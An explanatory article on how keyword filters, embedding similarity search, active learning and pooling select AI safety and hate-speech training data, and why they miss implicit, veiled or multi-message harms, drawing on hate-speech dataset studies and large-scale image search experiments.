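# Selecting AI safety training data by keyword and similarity search, and the harms this misses

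## How keyword and similarity search select examples, and how they miss harms

Safety training data is the material from which an AI model learns what is harmful and how to respond to it. Some of it trains the model itself, and some trains classifiers, which are programs that sort text or images into categories (here, harmful and harmless) to screen the model's inputs and outputs. A safety training example might be a threatening message labeled "harmful" or a request for a weapon paired with a refusal.

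Harmful items are rare in most collections of text and images, so dataset builders search for them. A keyword filter selects or removes texts that contain words from a fixed list. A similarity search selects the items that most resemble a few known cases. Both methods start from harms that someone already has in mind, and they may find little else. The resulting dataset may contain mostly prototypical harms, which are harms in their most familiar and explicit form, such as a slur or a direct request for a weapon. It may contain few rare or new harms, and few implicit harms, which a text conveys through stereotype, sarcasm or context without openly harmful words. Such a dataset has poor coverage, meaning that it contains too few of the different kinds of harm.

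### The cost of sampling at random

A random sample would avoid the problem because it would include each kind of harm in proportion to how often it occurs in the collection. But random sampling finds few harmful items when prevalence, the share of items in the collection that are harmful, is low. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of 1% prevalence, at which people who label 1,000 random documents find about ten of the kind they want.

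Many harms are rarer than that. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and said the rarity of such conversations makes them difficult to detect and measure. A team that wanted 1,000 of these messages would have to read about ten million. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues spent roughly $5,000 to have three crowd workers label each of 9,667 tweets for *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021). At that rate, labeling ten million messages would cost about $5 million.

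### Keyword filters

To use a keyword filter, a team writes a list of words and keeps every text in the pool that contains at least one of them. There are often more matches than the team can label, so it sends a random subset to annotators, who assign the labels. This subset can include both harmful texts and harmless ones that happen to contain a listed word, which the annotators mark as harmless. The annotators never see harmful texts that contain no listed word, because the filter excludes them.

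Two measures describe how well a selection has worked:

precision = harmful items selected ÷ all items selected

recall = harmful items selected ÷ all harmful items in the pool

A longer keyword list usually raises recall and lowers precision. Rahman and colleagues observe that lawyers looking for evidence in a company's files accept the lower precision and search very broadly, whereas people who compile hate-word lists tend to favour precision, because labelling each harmless match uses up part of the budget.

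Even a precise keyword can skew the results in a direction that is hard to foresee. Silcock and Löwe describe a search for news coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be useful. "Birth control" is more precise, but the coverage that uses this phrase leans heavily towards Catholic perspectives.

### Similarity search

A similarity search replaces the list of words with a handful of known examples, called seeds. It relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, and a neural network computes it so that similar items get similar numbers. The list typically runs to 4,096 numbers or fewer, according to Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*. The procedure has four steps:

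1. Compute an embedding for every item in the pool.
2. Compute an embedding for every seed with the same network.
3. Rank the pool by cosine similarity to the seeds. With several seeds, an item's score can be its similarity to whichever seed is closest.
4. Keep the top k items, where k is the number the team can afford to label.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

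cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A value of 1 means the embeddings point the same way, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0. Nearest-neighbour search finds the items whose embeddings are closest to that of a given item.

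The attraction is that a text can rank high without sharing a single word with any seed.

### Active learning

Active learning replaces the one-off search with a loop, in which the team uses the current classifier to choose unlabelled items for people to label next. The team trains a first classifier on the seeds and some harmless items. The classifier gives every text x in the pool a probability of being harmful, p(harmful | x). A selection rule picks a batch, annotators label it, and the team retrains the classifier on everything labelled so far. The loop stops when the labelling budget runs out.

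Rahman and colleagues compare two selection rules. One picks the texts with the highest p(harmful | x). The other, uncertainty sampling, picks the texts with the smallest |p(harmful | x) − 0.5|, where the classifier is least certain. For rare harms they favour the highest-probability rule, because the classifier needs as many harmful examples as possible. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, combine active learning with similarity search. They apply the selection rule only to the nearest neighbours of items that already have labels, which reduces computation on very large pools.

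Both rules that Rahman and colleagues compare depend on what the classifier has learnt so far. If a harmful text looks so unlike the seeds that it scores 0.01, that score marks it as neither likely nor uncertain, so neither rule selects it.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a pool of 1,000,000 messages contains 1,000 threats, a prevalence of 0.1%. Of these, 800 are openly worded. Another 150 are veiled, such as a polite remark about where somebody's children go to school. The last 50 resemble neither the other threats nor one another. The team has five seeds, all open threats, and keeps the 2,000 messages most similar to them.

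| Kind of threat | In the pool | In the top 2,000 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly worded | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Veiled | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Scattered | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| All | 1,000 | 762 | 76.2% |

Precision is 762 ÷ 2,000, or 38.1%. This is far better than a random draw of 2,000 messages, which would have contained about two threats. But open threats make up 80% of the harm in the pool and 99.7% of the harm in the selection, so a classifier trained on this selection would get few, if any, examples of veiled threats.

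Checking the selected messages doesn't show how many threats the search missed. Annotators who read all 2,000 will count 762 threats and know the precision exactly, but recall also depends on the 998,000 messages that nobody has read. The count would be 762 whether those messages contained no threats or 10,000. Setting aside part of the selection as a test set doesn't help, because the test set lacks the same kinds of threats, and a classifier that caught only open threats would find almost every threat in it. A diversity measure, which quantifies how varied a set of items is, also fails to show what is missing if the team computes it only on the selected messages.

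### Auditing what the search left behind

A random sample of the unselected items can reveal what a search missed. Lawyers have long experience with this, because courts expect them to search large document collections and defend the result. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of practice in that trade, insists that recall be measured against all the relevant documents in the entire collection, whatever technology did the searching, and adds that a statistical sample is enough to estimate it. Lawyers call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence.

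Two percentage points is far too coarse for rare harm. In the invented example, 238 threats remain among 998,000 unselected messages, an elusion of 0.024%. That looks negligible, although it amounts to nearly a quarter of all the threats. A sample of 2,399 would contain none of them more than half the time. An audit of 5,000 messages expects 5,000 × 238 ÷ 998,000, or 1.2 threats, and the chance that it finds none is

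(1 − 0.000238)^5,000 ≈ 0.30

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the team must read n messages, where

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.000238) ≈ 12,600

The one threat the audit finds may be an open threat that narrowly missed the cut, since 40 of the 238 missed threats are of that kind. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one veiled threat, the team would have to read about 20,000 messages, ten times as many as it originally labelled. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) raises the same difficulty about estimating prevalence at the start of a review, where a good estimate may need a large sample, with no guarantee that reading it saves any work. A clean audit of a few thousand items is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing. Still, 20,000 messages is only 2% of the pool, and for a serious harm a team might well think reading them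 is worth the money.

We can't tell from invented numbers whether real searches miss whole kinds of harm. That has to be measured, and the answer may differ from one harm to the next. A search could miss a kind of harm in three ways: no seed is close to it, the word list or embedding doesn't capture what makes it harmful, or no single example is harmful when read alone.

### No seed lies near the harm

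Seeds come from examples that annotators write or find, from user reports, or from red teaming, which means trying to make a model fail to expose its weaknesses. If a kind of harm is absent from all of these sources, the search has no example of it to start from. Active learning researchers call this the missed cluster effect. *DEUCE* (2025), a paper on active learning that begins without labels, credits Schütze and colleagues with first recognising the effect in text classification, in 2006.

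Silcock and Löwe tested whether selection strategies find kinds of hate speech missing from the starting examples. They used a corpus of 39,565 social media comments in which hate speech against religious groups made up 1.34% of the training pool. The starting set held 50 hateful comments, all aimed at Muslims, and 50 others. Each strategy then chose 1,000 more comments for labelling in ten rounds. The final classifier caught 2% of the hate against other religions when comments were chosen by uncertainty sampling, compared with 17% when they were chosen at random. Uncertainty sampling did worse because the classifier had learnt to recognise hate against Muslims and confidently classified hate against other religions as harmless, so those comments never looked doubtful enough to be selected.

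Another strategy, discriminative active learning, did much better, raising recall on the omitted groups to 55%. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones and selects those least like anything labelled so far, without using the first classifier's probabilities. The usual summary score, F1, combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and it differed little between discriminative active learning (0.16) and random sampling (0.13). Neither was significantly worse than the best F1 of any strategy, 0.18. Precision stayed below 0.2 for every strategy, so most of what each classifier flagged was not hate speech of the relevant kind.

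The same authors also found a task on which biased seeds hardly mattered. The seeds were all world news articles and left out sports, which was also part of the target, yet every active-learning strategy eventually found 86–91% of the sports articles. They tentatively suggest that the classifier could separate these topics well, so the first few sports articles it happened to find were enough. In legal document review, *Evaluation of Seed Set Selection Approaches and Active Learning Strategies* (2019) similarly found that the choice of seeds had a very modest effect overall, and a greater one in a collection where only 3.6% of documents were relevant. Even that prevalence is 36 times the one in the worked example.

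Roitblat (2020) reports more encouraging evidence in *Is there something I'm missing?*, which tested whether a search that misses documents also misses topics. He took 1,676 texts containing microaggressions, slights that express prejudice against a minority, and used a statistical method to sort them into 100 topics by the words they contain. A classifier that found 81% of the texts found at least one from every topic, as did an active-learning search that he stopped at about the same recall. But his searches started with examples drawn at random from a collection in which nearly half the texts were relevant, so the starting examples could come from many topics. A team looking for a harm that appears in one text in a thousand cannot arrange this. The result is good evidence that a search can miss documents without missing whole topics, but it does not cover searches whose starting examples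 are all of one kind.

### The word list or embedding does not register what makes it harmful

Keyword search misses veiled threats because they contain no word that a sensible list would include. An embedding could in principle do better, but it reflects whatever its network learnt to treat as similar. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Embeddings Should Capture Implicit Semantics, Not Just Surface Meaning*, argue that this is mostly topic and wording, because embedding models train on paraphrases and on search queries paired with matching documents, where sarcasm, stance and insinuation seldom determine the right answer. They tested 14 embedding models on datasets of implied meaning. On implicit hate speech, random guessing was right 27.5% of the time, a baseline that uses only which words occur reached 59.6%, and the best embedding reached 67.1%. The gap was much wider on the political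 leaning of news articles, where the word baseline reached 41.6% and the best embedding 71.5%. Embeddings therefore pick up some implied meaning, but they add little on implicit hate. These were mostly classification tests rather than searches from seed examples, but a feature that a trained classifier can hardly find in an embedding is unlikely to have much effect on a nearest-neighbour ranking.

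Similarity search can also miss negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that text similarity is usually based mainly on topic, so "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" count as similar. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports one pair of measurements on a long sentence about grant funding. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, while the similarity was 0.98 when one of the two sentences contained a negation. A message that urges an act and one that warns against it could score just as high.

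There may also be a mathematical ceiling. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a collection of n documents and ask what it would take for some query to retrieve any possible set of k of them. They require a margin γ: every wanted document must score at least 2γ higher than every unwanted one. Each set then needs a query vector of its own, the margin forces these vectors apart, and only so many of them fit into a space of d dimensions (d being how many numbers an embedding has). It follows that

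d ≥ ln C(n, k) ÷ ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. With γ = 0.1, a million documents and sets of 1,000, an embedding needs at least 3,296 numbers. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000.

To test whether the limit matters for easy questions, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a set of 50,000 short documents listing what invented people like, with 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X", each with two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right answers among their top 100 results. BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, came close to a perfect score. But keyword search handles synonyms poorly. When the researchers replaced the liked items in a 46-document version with synonyms ("spectacles" for "glasses"), BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while that of one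 strong embedding model, Qwen3, fell by 38.9%.

Later work suggests that the number of dimensions is not the main problem. Bangachev and colleagues proved that embeddings can come close to the best achievable margin with a dimension that grows in proportion to k and only logarithmically with the collection's size. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known right answers to compute a good query vector for each question in 20 search datasets, including LIMIT. These vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right answers on nearly all the datasets, while the query vectors that trained models produced rarely retrieved more than 50%. Fine-tuning the models on sample questions did not close the gap. On LIMIT, a Qwen3 model learnt its training questions perfectly but reached a recall of 6.8% on new ones.

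The theorem of Weller and colleagues does not by itself mean that a safety team's search will fail, because the team wants one particular set of documents, not every possible set. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which sets will fail, and they leave open what happens when a user tolerates some mistakes. The findings of Wikum and colleagues are more relevant to the team. A vector that would retrieve most of the veiled threats may well exist, but the embedding of an open threat need not be anywhere near it, and computing it directly requires labelled examples of veiled threats, which the team lacks. Such a vector is less certain to exist for a large category of harm, because the one clear exception to the 95% figure was a collection on COVID-19 in which a typical question had more than 500 right answers.

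### No single example is harmful when read alone

Keyword filters and similarity searches score one item at a time, so they can miss harms that only show across several items. For example, a user might ask in one week when a school lets out, how to trace a car's owner from its number plate, and where a certain woman works. Each question is ordinary on its own, but together they may be preparation for stalking. In May 2026, writing about self-harm and harm to others, OpenAI said that recognizing risk that only becomes clear over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signals can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation.

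Neither more seeds nor a better embedding of single messages would help here. The random audit fails too, because an annotator who reads the three messages separately will correctly mark each one harmless. The team has to change what counts as an item, for example by embedding and labelling whole conversations, which makes every label slower and more expensive to produce. Training data raises a related problem if examples that look harmless individually can together push a model towards bad behaviour. Some researchers therefore select examples by gradient, the direction in which training on an example would move the model's internal settings, rather than by what the text resembles.

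## Hate-speech datasets collected with keywords

Researchers have collected and published many hate-speech datasets using keywords, so others can test keyword search on real data by counting how much of each kind of abuse it found.

### Explicit and implicit abuse in six datasets

Explicit abuse contains an abusive word, such as "scum", while implicit abuse contains none, as when someone complains of never having "had an intelligent conversation with a woman". Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) give this last example in *Detection of Abusive Language*, where they compare six widely cited datasets. They counted a post as explicit if it contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. No lexicon is complete, so their count of explicit posts is a minimum. They also trained the same simple classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out posts from that dataset.

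None of the six datasets is a purely random sample, because such a sample would contain too few abusive posts. A team led by Founta estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Three teams used boosted random sampling, in which they started with a random sample and added posts that were more likely to be abusive, such as those by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The other three collected posts about topics that tend to attract abuse. F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100 here and averages the scores for abusive and harmless posts.

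| Dataset | Text from | Sampling | Explicit share of abuse | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | Boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Various | Boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Various | Topic | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | Topic | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar | Facebook | Topic | 32.7% | 70.4 |

The topic-based datasets contain more implicit abuse than the others, the reverse of what happened to the veiled threats in the worked example. This is probably because the search terms were not themselves abusive. To build the Waseem dataset, Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for 17 terms that often accompany abuse, including the tag "WomenAgainstFeminism". Such a search returns posts on the subject whether or not they contain slurs.

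### The cost of topic words

Implicit abuse contains fewer telltale words for a classifier to use, so F1 should fall as a dataset's share of explicit abuse falls. It mostly does, but F1 on the Waseem dataset is much higher than its explicit share would predict. This exception matters because the Waseem dataset was by far the most used in the field at the time.

Wiegand and colleagues traced the high score to the topics. Many of the abusive tweets in the Waseem dataset are about whether women should commentate on football, and the four words most strongly associated with abuse were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In the Founta dataset, the top-ranked words were almost all slurs and swear words. The other topic-based datasets had associations similar to Waseem's. "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words in the Warner dataset, which covers antisemitism,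 and ordinary Arabic first names were associated with abuse in the Kumar dataset.

The researchers trained a classifier on the Waseem data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were. A classifier like this may correctly label a sexist remark that contains no slur simply because the remark mentions football.

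They then deleted 25 topic words unrelated to abuse from the dataset, and F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Each deletion removed only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. They looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words, so the full effect is probably larger.

The dataset is also skewed by author. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier can score well by learning the writing style of those three accounts.

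The most informative test was to train a classifier on one dataset and evaluate it on another. The Waseem classifier scored 80.5 on its own dataset but between 53.0 and 61.7 on the other five. Classifiers trained on Kaggle and Founta scored 84.7 and 85.8 on each other's data. But the Kaggle classifier scored only 60.3 on Waseem and 62.5 on Kumar. Training on data collected by boosted random sampling therefore did not work well for topic-based data with much implicit abuse, although differences in platform and in the definition of abuse may account for part of the drop.

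To correct a skewed dataset, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random posts that contain the words that seem wrongly linked to abuse. Most random tweets containing "football" are harmless, so adding them stops the word from predicting abuse. They also suggest limiting the number of posts per author. Adding random posts works only for words that somebody has noticed, and they concede that fixing the four most obvious sports words would not fully repair the Waseem data.

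### Lists of slurs and lists of topics

"Keyword search" can mean searching for slurs or for topics. Searching for slurs directly excludes implicit abuse, because it selects posts by how people express hostility. Searching for topics does not, because it selects posts by what people are discussing.

In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) checked each abusive post in three datasets against two public word lists, one with 1,532 slurs and one with 298 swear words.

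| Dataset | How the team found posts | Abusive posts with no listed word |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Searched for slurs, then added posts by the users found | 22 of 1,430 (1.5%) |
| Founta | Random sample, boosted with slurs, swear words and negative sentiment | 2,292 of 4,965 (46%) |
| AbuseEval | Mostly neutral phrases, such as "you are" and "gun control" | 2,163 of 2,927 (74%) |

The figure for Davidson was almost guaranteed to be low, because the team had searched with the same slur list that Yin and Zubiaga used for counting. The teams also defined abuse differently. The Founta figure is much higher than the first table would suggest because Wiegand and colleagues used another lexicon and counted all abusive tweets, not only the hateful ones. Even so, 22 examples are hardly enough to teach a classifier to recognize implicit hate. Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT, an early language model,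 on each dataset separately, and all three classifiers tended to label abuse without listed words as normal speech.

Yin and Zubiaga generally advise against starting data collection from slurs, but they make an exception for reclaimed slurs, which some communities routinely use among themselves. A classifier that flags every such use silences the people it should protect. To avoid this, it needs training data with many harmless uses of slurs, which a slur search also finds. The Davidson team had told its annotators not to judge by single words, and they labelled 3,992 tweets containing a listed word as neither hateful nor offensive. The classifier trained on these labels wrongly flagged harmless slurs and swearing much less often than the other two.

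Such data is clearly needed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2021 test in which four detection systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs. The same systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because training data contains plenty of it. However, Yin and Zubiaga allow their exception only if the team ensures that the dataset also has enough implicit abuse. A slur search won't supply that, so the team needs a second source.

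### Both sampling methods on the same text

The six datasets differ in source as well as sampling, which weakens the comparison because people may write differently on Facebook and on Wikipedia. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied random and keyword sampling to the same two large labelled collections, one of Wikipedia discussion comments and one from the commenting platform Civil Comments. From each they drew random samples of 20,000 posts, and samples of 20,000 posts containing topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They drew another set from Civil Comments using only the word "Trump". The F1 scores in this table are for the abusive posts alone, so they are not comparable with those in the first table.

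| Source | Sampling | Abusive posts | Explicit share of abuse | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 64.0% | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia | Topic words | 6.2% | 65.2% | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 31.7% | 33.7 |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 9.3% | 39.2% | 28.9 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" only | 13.6% | 39.4% | 38.9 |

Scores again fell under topic sampling with the broad word list, by about 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. The Wikipedia drop could be because the topic samples contained less abuse to learn from, but that doesn't explain the drop on Civil Comments, where they contained more. Scores for the random samples from the two sources differed by 32 points, and Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling method.

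The explicit shares fit the earlier finding less well. Within a single source, topic words did not bring in more implicit abuse. The explicit share stayed about the same on Wikipedia and rose on Civil Comments. The high level of implicit abuse in the Kumar dataset may therefore be due more to the Facebook pages the team chose than to topic sampling.

Razo and Kübler's experiment can't show what topic words would retrieve from an unfiltered stream of posts, because they sampled from collections that other teams had already assembled. One of these, the Wikipedia collection, included extra comments by blocked users.

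It does show how much the explicit share depends on the lexicon. For the same random sample of Wikipedia comments, the share was 91% with a lexicon of 2,989 words, 80% with one of 551, and 64% with a list of 151 words that native speakers had checked. The longest lexicon, which Wiegand told them he had used, also matched 77% of the harmless comments. The 551-word lexicon still included "aloof" and "gossip". The percentages in the first table are therefore rough, although Wiegand and colleagues had read a sample of posts and were fairly confident that the order of the datasets was right.

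### Pooling

Rahman and colleagues tried to do without word lists altogether. They borrowed pooling from the evaluation of search engines, where several different systems each nominate documents and people judge only the nominated ones. Applied to hate speech, it works as follows:

1. Collect a large random sample of posts. Theirs held 13.6 million English tweets from May and June 2017.
2. Train several kinds of classifier on several existing hate-speech datasets. They combined five kinds with five datasets, which makes 25 classifiers.
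3. Let every classifier score every tweet, and put a tweet in the pool if at least one score exceeds a threshold t.
4. Draw tweets from the pool at random and have people label them until the budget runs out.

The last step is a random draw because the top-ranked tweets were less varied. A lower t increases variety but also lets in more harmless tweets.

Of the tweets they labelled this way, 14.1% were hateful. To measure how far the dataset reaches beyond familiar vocabulary, they introduced relative coverage:

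relative coverage = 100 × (N_T − N_TH) ÷ N_TH

N_T is the number of hateful posts in the dataset, and N_TH is the number of those posts that contain a known hate word. Their pooled dataset scored 14.6%, and the Founta dataset, which mixes random and keyword sampling, scored 10.4%. They scored four keyword-only datasets at 0%.

They describe relative coverage as the percentage of hateful posts that contain no known hate word, but their formula does not match that description because its denominator is not N_T. If the published figures follow the formula, 12.7% of the hateful posts in the pooled dataset and 9.4% of those in Founta lack a known hate word. The order of the datasets stays the same.

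The zeros follow from assuming that every post in the four datasets contains a hate word, so that no hateful post can lack one. But one of the four is the Waseem dataset, whose creators searched for topics. Wiegand and colleagues found no abusive word in more than half of its abusive tweets. An actual count would probably have been well above zero, and perhaps above the figure for pooling.

Relative coverage is also narrow. It measures only whether hate goes beyond a word list, so a dataset could score well even if all its hateful examples were variations on one stereotype.

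Rahman and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of pooling. A tweet that all 25 classifiers score below t never reaches an annotator, and the classifiers were trained on earlier datasets, at least four of which were collected with keywords. If those datasets lack some kind of hate, the pool may lack it too. The researchers reply that a classifier learns from all the words in its training data, so it can nominate some hateful tweets that contain no hate words, as the 14.6% shows.

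They then trained three classifiers on part of the new dataset and tested them on the rest. BERT, the best of the three, had an F1 on hateful tweets of 47.8 when the tweets contained known hate words and 26.7 when they did not. The drop may be because classifiers rely on familiar words, but only 15 of the hateful test tweets had no hate word, and BERT detected four of them. One more or one fewer would have changed recall by almost seven percentage points. Hate was also rarer among tweets without hate words, at 5% against 19%, which lowers F1 even for an equally good classifier.

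Annotators also had trouble recognising hate in tweets without hate words. All three annotators agreed that 3.36% of tweets with a hate word were hateful, compared with 0.19% of those without. Even when a search finds implicit hate, people have to recognise it before it can enter the dataset as an example of hate.

Pooling needs earlier datasets, which many languages lack, so the team also tried active learning. Starting from five hateful and five harmless tweets, it found about 80% of the hateful tweets after people had labelled half of the collection. This reduces the labelling needed, but pooling had already selected every tweet in the collection, so the experiment can't show whether active learning would find hate that pooling had missed.

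### Checking keywords against random samples

For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) collected Nigerian tweets by keyword, by active learning and at random, and counted how many of the hateful ones contained none of their keywords. The keyword list had 89 words associated with hate and 45 names for groups that are often its targets. For the active-learning sample, they started from the keyword sample and labelled 100 high-scoring tweets from a pool of 100 million in each of 25 rounds. They also had people label 30,000 random tweets, of which only 0.16% were hateful.

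| Sample | Hateful tweets with none of the keywords |
|---|---|
| Keywords | 7.5% |
| Active learning | 72.5% |
| Random | 93.8% |

The keywords would have missed nearly all the hate in the random sample. That sample contained only about 48 hateful tweets, but about 45 of them (93.8%) had no keyword, too many to be explained by chance. The result does depend on the list, which has only 134 words. A tweet with none of those words may still contain some other insult, so the 93.8% doesn't measure implicit hate.

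The figure for active learning is the best evidence in this field that a search can find hate beyond the keywords it started with. The classifier started with tweets chosen by keyword, but most of the hateful tweets it ended up finding contained no keywords. These tweets were also more varied than the keyword sample. The average distance between their embeddings was larger by about two fifths of the gap between the keyword sample and the random one. A final classifier trained on them did significantly better on random tweets than one trained on the keyword sample.

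Random samples also show how much selected test sets overstate a classifier's performance. The Nigerian team's models had an average precision (precision summarised over all levels of recall) of 83% to 90% on selected data and 34% on the random sample. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Publicly available models averaged 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

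Much of that gap comes from how rare hate is in real tweets. Only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful, and average precision falls as hateful posts become rarer, because there are more harmless posts to mistake for them. HateDay also compared the targets of the hate. Political hate was more common in real tweets than in academic datasets in eight of the twelve languages and countries, and in ten of the twelve it was over-represented among the hateful tweets that the best model missed. Models did better where the targets in the datasets resembled those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), but the number of labelled examples had no significant relationship with performance. Twelve data points can't establish a cause, but they suggest that a team with money for more labels should check which targets its dataset lacks before collecting more examples.

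### Current language models and implicit hate

Most of the classifiers above are small and old. Language models trained on a large part of the internet may have learned about stereotypes and sarcasm there, in which case a gap in the safety data would matter less.

Recent tests suggest that this knowledge helps, but that models still tend to do worse on implicit harm than on explicit harm. *Harm or Humor* (2026) tested models on harmful jokes. On Arabic jokes, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 85.6% on explicit harm and 71.9% on implicit harm. In English, some of Google's Gemini models did only marginally worse on implicit harm. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), ordinary prompting methods caught between 42% and 59% of hateful posts. A system in which a moderating model consults models that represent particular communities caught 75%, but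 it still made mistakes on stereotypes that require social and political background knowledge.

A high detection rate can also mislead. The Arabic model ALLaM detected 92% of the implicit and 98% of the explicit harm in the Arabic jokes, but its overall accuracy was 55.8%, which suggests that it also flagged many harmless jokes. Sabadin and colleagues guarded against this by testing whether systems rank hateful sentences above harmless ones with similar wording. They tested five systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models (language models trained to screen text for harm), in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script.

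Only one of these recent projects also changed how the data was selected. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 10,000 Persian tweets without using keywords. They chose half at random and spread the other half evenly across the full range of hate scores from an existing classifier. Annotators labelled 31% of the tweets hateful, but only 7% of the hateful ones implicit. In one implicit tweet, the writer asks Iran's clerics "what colour rope do you prefer", a threat of hanging with no hateful words.

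Llama 3 and Gemma 3, two openly available models that the team fine-tuned on this data, reached an F1 of about 84 on explicit hate and between 3 and 6 on implicit hate. Implicit hate made up 22% of the hate missed by GPT-5, which the team did not fine-tune, and 31% of the hate missed by Llama 3. The smaller share doesn't prove that GPT-5 caught more implicit hate, because it missed more hate overall. GPT-5 also often mistook harmless metaphors for hate. Leaving out the keywords removed one bias from the selection, but it did not produce many examples of implicit hate. These made up 7% of the hateful tweets, or roughly 215, of which about 170 would have been available for training.

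## Similarity search for rare image classes among ten billion photos

The strongest evidence for similarity search comes from experiments on photographs with SEALS (Similarity search for Efficient Active Learning and Search). This method, by Coleman and colleagues, saves computation by scoring only the nearest neighbours of labelled items instead of the whole pool. It found almost as much as a full scan did, even though it could easily miss parts of a class that lie far from the seeds.

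### How SEALS works

SEALS runs separately for each class, such as "monster truck". The standard run has five steps:

1. Start with 100 labelled images: 5 that show the class and 95 random ones that do not.
2. Find the k nearest neighbours of each labelled image. These neighbours are the candidates. In most experiments k was 100.
3. Train a simple classifier on the embeddings of the labelled images.
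4. Label the candidate that the selection rule ranks highest, and add its k nearest neighbours to the candidates. Repeat until there are 100 new labels.
5. Retrain the classifier and return to step 4. Stop at 2,000 labels.

Step 4 lets the search reach images that may not be close to any seed, because a newly labelled monster truck image adds its own neighbours to the candidates. With 2,000 labels there could be 200,000 candidates, but the neighbourhoods overlap, and one experiment had only about 40,000.

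Uncertainty sampling suits a team that mainly wants an accurate classifier. If the team instead wants to collect as many examples of the class as possible, a task called active search, it picks the candidates most likely to belong to the class.

### Neighbours compared with a full scan

Coleman and colleagues ran each search twice, once with SEALS and once over the whole pool. They trained the embedding network on 500 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and searched for 450 of the others, so the network had not learnt the classes in the test. They also used 153 classes from OpenImages, a larger collection of photographs from Flickr. The table gives average results for the highest-probability rule after 2,000 labels.

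| | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the pool | 639,906 | 6.8 million |
| Prevalence of each class | 0.114–0.203% | 0.002–0.088% |
| Share of the pool that SEALS considered | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Recall with SEALS | 74.2% | 35.1% |
| Recall with a full scan | 74.5% | 35.1% |

On ImageNet, 2,000 labels cover 0.31% of the pool, so a random sample of that size would contain about 0.31% of the images in each class.

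The largest test used 10 billion public images from an internet company, and hired annotators labelled images as the search selected them. The classes included "sushi", "bowling" and "hawk". With uncertainty sampling, k = 10,000 and 1,500 labels, SEALS considered about 0.1% of the images. Its classifiers had a mean average precision across the classes of 0.504, compared with 0.508 for a full scan. A selection round took seconds on one machine, while the full scan took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores. The precision figures come from the OpenImages test set. The true recall is unknown because nobody has labelled all 10 billion images.

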